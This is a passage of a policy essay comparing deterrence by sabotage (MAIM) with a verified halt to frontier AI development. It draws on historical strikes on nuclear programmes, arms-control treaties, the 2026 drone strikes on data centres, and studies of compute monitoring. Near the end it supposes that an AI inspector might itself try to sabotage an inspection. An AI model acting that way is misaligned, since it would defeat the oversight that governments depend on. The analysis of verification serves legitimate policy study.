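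Such misunderstandings are hard to reproduce when Western players act as China. Of the 35 in-person games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. The researchers found that players generally portrayed the Chinese government as consistent and at least as careful about safety as the American one. This portrayal may be accurate, but it is evidence of what the players believed about China.

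A better test of MAIM would put separate American and Chinese teams through the same scenario many times. In some runs the teams could announce red lines and carry out sabotage, in others they could sign an agreement with inspections, and in others they could do both. The organisers would also vary how much damage sabotage does and record which projects the teams considered and abandoned. They would still need evidence from outside the game to decide which level of damage was realistic.

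## The historical record: attacks on weapons programmes and arms control

States have attacked one another's weapons programmes, especially nuclear ones, and have also negotiated limits on weapons they feared. None of these cases involved anything like superintelligence, but past attacks give a rough idea of how much damage sabotage does to a determined government, which war-game designers have had to guess. The target may give up, lose some time, or respond with a larger and better hidden effort.

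### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and advocates of preventive strikes have cited the raid ever since.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on several new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route to a bomb, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. That programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

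The Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was poorly suited to producing plutonium for a bomb. International inspectors had access to the site, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had misused the reactor. The raid did not end Iraq's programme, which turned to enriching uranium in secret facilities. It ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when inspectors with intrusive powers learned how far the work had gone and dismantled it.

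Iraq's inefficiency accounts for part of the ten-year delay, and Israel could not have counted on it, so a supporter of MAIM who might welcome a similar delay to superintelligence cannot assume that sabotage would produce one. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief published by the journal *International Security*, warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. This would be especially harmful to MAIM, which depends on states being able to find the projects they threaten to sabotage.

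Some targets do give up after an attack. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert, and Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help and soon afterwards fell into civil war, so it is hard to say how much the raid contributed to its restraint.

### Sabotage, agreement and bombardment in Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is the most useful single case because it has faced covert sabotage, a negotiated limit and open attack. The sabotage began with Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. The 11% share that MIRI cites is about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges.

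Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ. The Obama administration internally estimated eighteen months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government thought the delay was shorter, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the attack. Stuxnet was also a poor warning. Its makers designed it to look like a run of technical failures, so Iran's leaders could not learn from it which activity would bring another attack.

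In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers to reduce its installed centrifuges to about 6,000. This removed about 13,000 machines, thirteen times as many as Stuxnet had broken. Iran also shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. Sanctions had done much to persuade Iran to negotiate, and fear of an Israeli attack may have helped, so the agreement was not the result of diplomacy alone. Many of the limits were also due to expire after ten or fifteen years.

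The agreement did not get that far. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days started enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. A leaked preliminary American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor in November 2026, the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment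 plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown.

Iran declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

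The agency also does not know what became of the uranium itself. International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts the stockpile at 441 kilograms. Iran had enriched this uranium to as much as 60%, and by the IAEA's measure it would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In June 2026 the agency told its members that it had no information about the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

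The strikes on Iran destroyed a great deal of equipment, but they also deprived the attackers of their best source of information. Inspectors had weighed and sealed Iran's uranium until the day the bombing began, and now foreign governments have to rely on their spies. In November 2026 Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the country is under threat of attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to have the opposite effect and give states leverage to demand inspections. Iran may be using the threat as an excuse, but a government that expects more bombing has reason to hide whatever is left.

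### Why nobody attacked China's bomb

Iraq, Syria and Iran were much weaker than their attackers. The closest precedent for an attack between great powers is one that the United States considered but never carried out, against China's first nuclear weapons sites. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations, according to a summary of the paper's findings by the National Security Archive (2001), the Washington research institute where Burr and Richelson worked. Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also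 discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

This episode shows, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, that fear of a rival's sudden rise can lead governments to consider drastic measures. But China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 without being attacked, and the reasons no attack took place are at least as relevant to MAIM as the planning.

In July 1963 Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had military action in mind, but some people around him evidently did. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White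 House meeting that June. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on Chinese sites, in a passage that the State Department left out of its published record. Khrushchev showed no interest in a joint effort. Without his support, an American attack would have risked war with China and a crisis with the Soviet Union, which was still formally China's ally.

American intelligence was also incomplete. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but radioactive debris from the test showed that it used uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant could have killed people and started a war without preventing the explosion.

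The argument that seems to have carried most weight was that a Chinese bomb would change much less than people feared, as a State Department study concluded in October 1963. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study found that the United States would remain so far ahead that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The study expected China to go on supporting border conflicts and revolutions, and recommended no change in US policy. It judged that the bomb's main value to China would be to deter attacks on Chinese territory, according to the National Security Archive. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received the study favourably, and in September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

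Defenders of MAIM can fairly say that superintelligence is different, because it might remove the kind of asymmetry that reassured Rusk. A government that believed this would have a stronger motive to attack than Kennedy had. But American officials already knew what a nuclear weapon does and only had to work out what China could do with a few. Officials facing a foreign AI project would have to judge a forecast about a technology nobody had yet seen, and they could probably commission a reassuring study easily.

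Unlike today, China could not strike back at American cities in 1964. The same hesitation appeared in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked Chinese nuclear sites. China had a few nuclear weapons by then, and again nobody attacked the sites.

### Data centres under fire

On 1 March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on the public cloud, meaning computing that a company rents out to many customers.

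Iran's strikes damaged Amazon's data centres and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to fight fires caused further damage, according to an early report (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that if one fails, the others can take over its work. This safeguard failed in the Emirates because the attack disabled two of the three zones at once (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Customers lost banking, payment, delivery and business services (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

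Many of these services came back quickly. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM, which had itself gone offline, reported within days that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again, as Amazon's customers moved to its sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. One large Abu Dhabi bank's app was still down.

The data centre buildings have fared much worse. In September 2026 AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain, where the whole region was effectively offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then re-established themselves elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in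 Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

| What the attacks affected | Condition within days | Condition after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' services | Many running again from other regions, some still down | Most re-established elsewhere |
| Data with copies elsewhere | Available once customers had moved | Available |
| Data held only at the worst-hit sites | Unavailable | Amazon unable to restore it |
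| The worst-hit sites | Offline | Still offline, with replacement under way |

These results support both sides of the argument about sabotage. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and cheap drones can put one out of action for more than half a year. But the organisation using it may lose only a few days. An AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, as a bank can with its account records. To resume a large training run, however, it would also need a comparable group of chips elsewhere, which a food-delivery app would not need to restore its service. Destroying one site would therefore hurt a developer with no spare capacity far more than one with several large sites. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure.

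An airstrike also hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on 6 April 2026. The centre supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The university's president wrote in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026) that the strike destroyed servers and decades of research data. An economics professor there told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Both men had reason to emphasise the harm. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure on Iranian campuses, so the strike is not evidence of an attempt to stop Iranian AI.

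In March a missile had hit a data centre of the state-owned Bank Sepah, also in Tehran, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Online banking was down afterwards, but The Jerusalem Post reported that the disruption had started the day before with an apparent cyberattack. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the outage each attack caused. States that combined hacking with missiles under MAIM would have the same difficulty telling which method worked.

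Iran was not trying to hold back American AI either. RUSI suggests that it wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt daily life, and send a message to companies that support the American military. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings were used for any military work. If Iran wanted to make the United States stop fighting, it failed. It threatened 18 American technology companies at the end of March and then claimed to have "destroyed" an Amazon facility in Bahrain, though bne IntelliNews could not verify the claim (*IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*). In July, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), it again claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's infrastructure there, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction.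 Amazon's public status page did not confirm it.

Critics of MAIM doubted that governments would ever regard a data centre as an acceptable target. The events of 2026 weaken that objection somewhat, although in each case a war was already under way. No government has yet started a war to destroy a data centre, as the upper rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder would require.

The Emirates responded much as Iraq had after Osirak, by seeking better protection for their facilities. They are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the largest projects would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The expense will probably deter most builders for now, but a government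 becomes more willing to pay after an attack. Moving data centres underground would somewhat weaken MAIM, which depends on their being vulnerable.

### What agreements between great powers achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues looked to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, for a way to preserve such vulnerability. Each country monitored the other with satellites and radar instead of sending inspectors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them, and could take complaints to a permanent joint commission.

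The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stopped both sides from building nationwide missile defences. The Soviet Union kept one system around Moscow, and the United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of full operation. In at least one serious violation, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland from where the treaty allowed such radars. American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The United States had complained for six years without bombing it. That delay was tolerable because a single radar could not have won a war, but it would be much too long for an intelligence recursion that took months.

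The treaty did not limit offensive weapons. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for a time, but both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their strategic warhead arsenals grew well into the 1980s. This makes the treaty a closer analogy to MAIM than Hendrycks and colleagues may have intended, because the competition it was supposed to stabilise continued.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted almost thirty years. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that it needed defences against missiles from smaller states and terrorists, and it left in June 2002. Russia objected but did not retaliate with force. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, missile technology had improved, and the United States had concluded that it would be safer without the limit on missile defences.

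The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Harriman negotiated in 1963, prohibits all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits them underground as long as the debris stays within the country. This scope follows closely from what the parties could observe. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. An underground test could pass for an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites at least seven times a year. The Soviet Union offered no more than three inspections. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest without inspections.

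The original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, never resumed atmospheric testing, and the treaty is still in force after 63 years. But they continued to develop weapons, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty, all underground, than before it. France and China refused to sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Kennedy had considered attacking China's weapons programme but did not, and the treaty he obtained did not bind China, which went on to test its first bomb.

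The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to a pause in building. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets of large warships, scrap many that they had built or were building, and, with a few exceptions, build no new battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval officers could observe. The navies then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or America, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and the naval race resumed.

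In all three cases the parties halted something large and visible, and their rivalry moved to whatever the agreement did not cover. Supporters of a halt to AI should expect the same. If governments cap training runs, developers will put more effort into algorithms. Scher and colleagues anticipate this and propose restricting research as well, but restrictions on research have no encouraging precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention is still in force, so how long a treaty lasts is weak evidence of whether its parties comply.

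### Duration and ending

| Case | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on Osirak, 1981 | Work on one reactor | Permanently for the reactor; Iraq neared a bomb by another route in about ten years | War and inspections dismantled the new programme from 1991 |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months to two years | Iran replaced and added machines |
| Strikes on Iran, from June 2025 | Most known enrichment plants | Unknown | Unresolved, with inspectors shut out |
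| Agreement with Iran, 2015 | About 13,000 centrifuges and most of the enriched uranium | About three years from its start in 2016 | The United States left, then Iran exceeded the limits |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | Almost 30 years | The United States withdrew with notice |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | 63 years so far | Still in force |
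| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | New battleships above agreed limits | About 14 years | Japan withdrew with notice |

The agreements between great powers generally lasted longer than the delays caused by attacks, and their endings were easier to foresee. The two treaties that lapsed did so after one party gave notice of withdrawal, six months ahead in one case and two years ahead in the other. A delay caused by an attack ends when the target recovers, and the attacker may not find out. The agreement with Iran is the exception on both counts, because it was short and the United States abandoned it without a notice period. Both MAIM and the draft treaty of November 2025 are meant to end in supervised development of superintelligence, and the states involved would have to be willing to talk to each other to arrange it.

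To match a long agreement, a state would have to keep attacking. Suppose each successful attack on an AI project delays it by two years, the upper estimate for Stuxnet. A 30-year delay would then take 15 successful attacks in a row. If the attacker had a 90% chance each time of finding and disabling the rebuilt project, the chance of all 15 succeeding would be 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If each attack caused a ten-year delay, three would be enough, and the chance would be about 73%. The two-year delay seems more relevant to AI, since chips are quicker to replace than a reactor. The calculation treats every attack as equally likely to succeed, but Iraq and Iran both became harder to watch after they were first bombed. Repeated attacks would be unnecessary if the threat alone deterred the rival, but neither Iraq nor Iran gave up after being attacked.

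These comparisons rest on very few cases, which are not a random sample. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys the cases in which states bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. A state that quietly gave up its plans because it feared an attack would leave little trace, so the known cases may understate what threats achieve. But the attackers picked weaker countries without nuclear weapons, which were the least dangerous to attack. No nuclear power has bombed the weapons programme of another. If the same danger kept the United States or China from attacking a rival's data centres, threats of sabotage would achieve less than the delays in the table suggest.

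Selection bias also makes arms control agreements look more effective than they are, because governments tend to agree to limit weapons that they can monitor and do not badly want. In 1972 neither superpower had a missile defence that worked well, and in 1922 the naval powers were glad to stop paying for battleships. Frontier AI, by contrast, is useful to both governments that would have to give it up, and their companies already earn money from it.

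## Technical studies of monitoring and disruption

Governments have mostly placed limits on weapons they could watch one another build, such as battleships and missile defences. AI development is harder to watch. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the chips inside may be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or do research, and the building looks much the same in each case. A negotiated halt and MAIM both depend on telling these activities apart, although each requires different information.

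A halt like the one in the draft treaty of November 2025 would require inspectors to find nearly all AI chips, measure how much training people do with them, and detect banned research. Each government under MAIM must instead judge from outside whether its rival is close to a recursion, in time to stop it.

| | Negotiated halt | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | Every cluster above 16 H100s | Sites large enough for a recursion |
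| **What the chips do** | Whether they train new models | Whether AI systems are doing research without human direction |
| **What researchers do** | Whether anyone works on banned methods | Whether people still direct the work |
| **Time available** | Until secret training and research add up to a dangerous system | Until the recursion gives the builder a decisive advantage |
| **Who looks** | Inspectors and spies | Spies at first, and inspectors if states admit them |

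It is especially hard to tell what chips are being used for, and this is a bigger problem for MAIM than for a halt. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on the draft that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow network cables that let a company run its models but not train new ones. A recursion would include some training, but much of it would be finished models writing code and planning experiments, which resembles a busy commercial service.

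### The size of a hidden site

By the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a secret training site would need about 1,600 to reach the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ in the same time. Each chip draws roughly a kilowatt, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |
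| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,600 | 1.6 MW | 1 week | 2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, examine in *How to Catch a GPU* how small a site can be before each method of finding it fails. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that identifies data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

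Other clues also become weaker as sites get smaller. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out in a utility's records, though it could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A 100-kilowatt load is typical of a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Small sites also employ fewer people who might reveal them.

A government could therefore break the treaty's main limit in a week at a site that satellites would probably miss, or in four months inside a shipping container. But a hidden site of 1,600 chips would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the commercial run in the earlier example. The low limit gives inspectors a margin, because the easiest violations to hide are also the smallest.

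Some other proposals would allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, four of which set a firm limit on training. The draft treaty's limit is the lowest, one other proposal sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two set it at 10²⁷. To exceed the limit within a year, a cheat would need about 32 H100s under a limit of 10²⁴, 320 under 10²⁵ and 32,000 under 10²⁷. Only the site with 32,000 would be large enough for analysts to find reliably. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it allows everyone to train far more capable models and leaves less room for error.

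Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most sites of 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Deliberate concealment would make the search harder, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. To set a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips, they start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to a company. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A single site with a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, so the more realistic danger is several smaller sites.

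Better algorithms would make the search harder every year. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a job that takes 100,000 chips today will take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Inspectors would then be looking for something the size of a hotel's cooling plant.

The supply of AI chips is easier to control because few companies can make them or their key parts. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and could stop production if tracking failed. If no new chips went missing, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement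 began. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a secret stockpile would also shrink over time.

The initial search would still take more than a year under the schedule projected in the draft treaty's appendix, although the treaty sets a 120-day deadline for declarations. Authorities would register sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10 and those with 100 by day 100. They would finish registering clusters of 16 chips in the second year.

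### Inspecting the chips that states declare

Inspectors can learn much more once they are inside a site. They can watch the equipment with tamper-proof cameras and measure its power use and network traffic. The operator can also record what each chip does, and inspectors can rerun a sample of the recorded jobs. If the results do not match, the record is false. Researchers are working on cryptographic "proofs of training" that would let a company show how it trained a model without revealing the model.

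Chips could eventually do some of the monitoring. A chip might report what kind of work it is doing, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a state cheating in secret. Until then, their proposal would rely on inspectors with physical access. If the inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

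Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcement into three tasks and sort the eight proposals' methods accordingly:

| Task | Main methods | Proposals that include any | Effect of stricter computing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent violations at known sites | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeated jobs, approval before training | 8 of 8 | Costs rise, but the methods still work |
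| Keep track of new chips | Factory inspections, production records, export controls, a register of locations | 8 of 8 | Tracking still works, though secret factories may eventually become feasible |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, aircraft, electricity records, informants, interviews | 6 of 8 | Detection fails before the other two tasks do |

The proposals focus most on known sites, with 15 kinds of measure for these compared with 8 for finding hidden sites. Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors on site. Only the draft treaty would concentrate chips at a limited number of declared sites, and only two proposals would cap chip production.

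Koopmanschap and Barten consider the known sites manageable because, in the worst case, someone can cut the power to the whole building. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A government that wanted to keep its chips running could refuse to cut the power, and its rival would again have to threaten force.

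The draft treaty has a similar weakness. A state that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. A veto would at least alert the other side, which would still have its own spies and satellites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no member has ever used the procedure.

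### Research that needs only a few chips

Research is the hardest part of a halt to verify, because much of it needs so little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in a day and a half. The draft treaty would not require anyone to declare a cluster of that size or get permission for a run of that length.

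Small experiments have limits, however, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret research group would eventually need a large cluster to test its results. Inspectors could review the code for every substantial training run at declared sites and look for methods that nobody had published or approved. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it could stop secret research from reaching the largest data centres, even if inspectors never found the researchers. The check would fail against a project that had its own large hidden site.

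The study lists 28 measures, some of which are not ready for use:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, espionage, interviews, international search warrants |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI models write |
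| Spread of dangerous technology | 3 | Limits on AI that can do AI research, protection of algorithms and model weights |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best way to uncover secret projects. Governments could offer rewards and grant asylum to informants and their families. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. Since only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, investigators could keep in touch with a good share of them. Scher acknowledges that the same tools could help a government persecute dissidents or suppress legitimate science.

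Criminal penalties would discourage many researchers who might never be caught. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% a year's worth of current advances would take ten years, and algorithms would improve by about 12% a year instead of threefold. But a smaller group might concentrate on the best ideas, so progress would probably fall by less than effort.

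Automated research could invalidate this estimate. At present a secret project needs both experts and chips, and experts can refuse to join, or can later quit or report the project. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips, and its owners can copy the AI researchers. Companies may accept intrusive monitoring of AI systems more readily than of their employees, but inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. A halt would be much easier to verify if it began before AI could do most of this research.

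### Judging a rival from outside

In MAIM's initial form, a government would lack most of these inspections. Arnold's critique, a guest article in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons why the government might misjudge its rival.

Arnold mainly objects that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of using data can matter just as much and are much harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold would have governments also track these innovations, along with talent and energy.

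The same problem affects a halt, since a limit on computing power does little to control how efficiently someone uses it. The draft treaty would therefore let its technical body test models that developers train below the limit, and lower the limit if those models become too capable. Under MAIM, a government has no comparable access to its rival's unreleased models and may have to infer their abilities from products, stolen documents and informants.

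Progress may also be too fast for observers to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, too short for any committee of analysts to reach a judgement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would make this objection much weaker. Even then, rivals would have to detect, confirm and sabotage it within a response window that may shrink as states acquire more chips. Leaders who fear finding out too late have a reason to attack on weak evidence.

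A rival would also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and there are more in Europe and China. The kind of recursion MAIM is meant to deter would need a great deal of computing power, which narrows the search to the largest operators, but the rival still wouldn't know which of their data centres to worry about.

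Finally, espionage can provoke conflict. A spy who measures a rival's progress can usually steal the technology too, so the rival cannot tell whether the spying is meant to keep the peace or win the race. Both sides also have reason to hide their work or spread false information about it, because rivals are less likely to attack a project that seems less advanced.

False alarms could be a greater problem than any one of these difficulties suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government watches 100 large data centres, one of which is running a recursion. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising it, but they also wrongly suspect 5% of the ordinary sites. On average they would flag about six sites, about five of them wrongly, so a flagged site would have only a 15% chance of running the recursion. If inspections reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, that chance would rise to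 90%.

Under the draft treaty, a government in this position could, if the Council agreed, ask for inspections of all six sites and stay well within the annual limit. Under MAIM without inspections, it would have to either sabotage data centres that were probably harmless or wait for better evidence while the recursion continued. Covert sabotage is less dangerous than a missile strike, but if five of every six attacks were mistaken, the builder would learn very little about where the red line is.

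### Winning transparency through threats

MIRI argues that using threats to win inspections is circular, because such a threat is credible only if the state making it can already tell when its rival crosses the red line. Studies of detection help show how far this objection holds. Without its rival's cooperation, a government can locate most of the rival's large data centres and estimate how many chips they contain. It usually cannot tell what those chips are doing unless it has a source inside the company or access to its network.

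It could therefore make a credible early threat against something visible, such as the construction of a very large data centre. This would break the circle, but it would mean adopting the early red line that MIRI recommends, which also covers ordinary frontier development.

Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on spies at first, but the United States and China may not be equally able to spy on each other. Arnold thinks China would find it easier, since American companies have lax security and work in an open society, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on its surveillance. China does publish many of its models, which reveals something about its progress. If Arnold is right, the United States would need inspections more than China would, but would have less reliable evidence to support its demands for them.

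MIRI adds that governments should distrust transparency obtained by force. A state that admits inspectors to avoid an attack has a reason to show them a harmless site and move the important work elsewhere. Inspectors would need a reliable list of the country's chips to know whether they had seen everything, so a demand to inspect one suspicious project could grow into one for a national inventory.

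For the longer term, the proponents suggest AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system would examine a company's code and instructions on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules. A human inspector might learn or leak trade secrets, but the AI could be erased after the visit. Hendrycks and colleagues present the idea as speculative and see it as useful once AI development needs fewer chips or is less centralised.

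Arnold replies that tools that do not yet exist cannot support deterrence today and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. This objection is strongest for the period before any agreement. Scher proposes a very similar system for a halt and notes that programmers already use AI to check code for bugs and security flaws. Adapting such tools to look for banned research may not take long.

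The larger difficulty is trusting the result. A company could trick the AI inspector into overlooking something, and the AI might itself try to sabotage the inspection. Both governments would also need proof that the AI inspector had read the code the chips were actually running at every inspection. That proof requires the same cameras, measurements and physical access as other inspections, so AI could make human inspectors less intrusive but not unnecessary.

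### What sabotage would destroy

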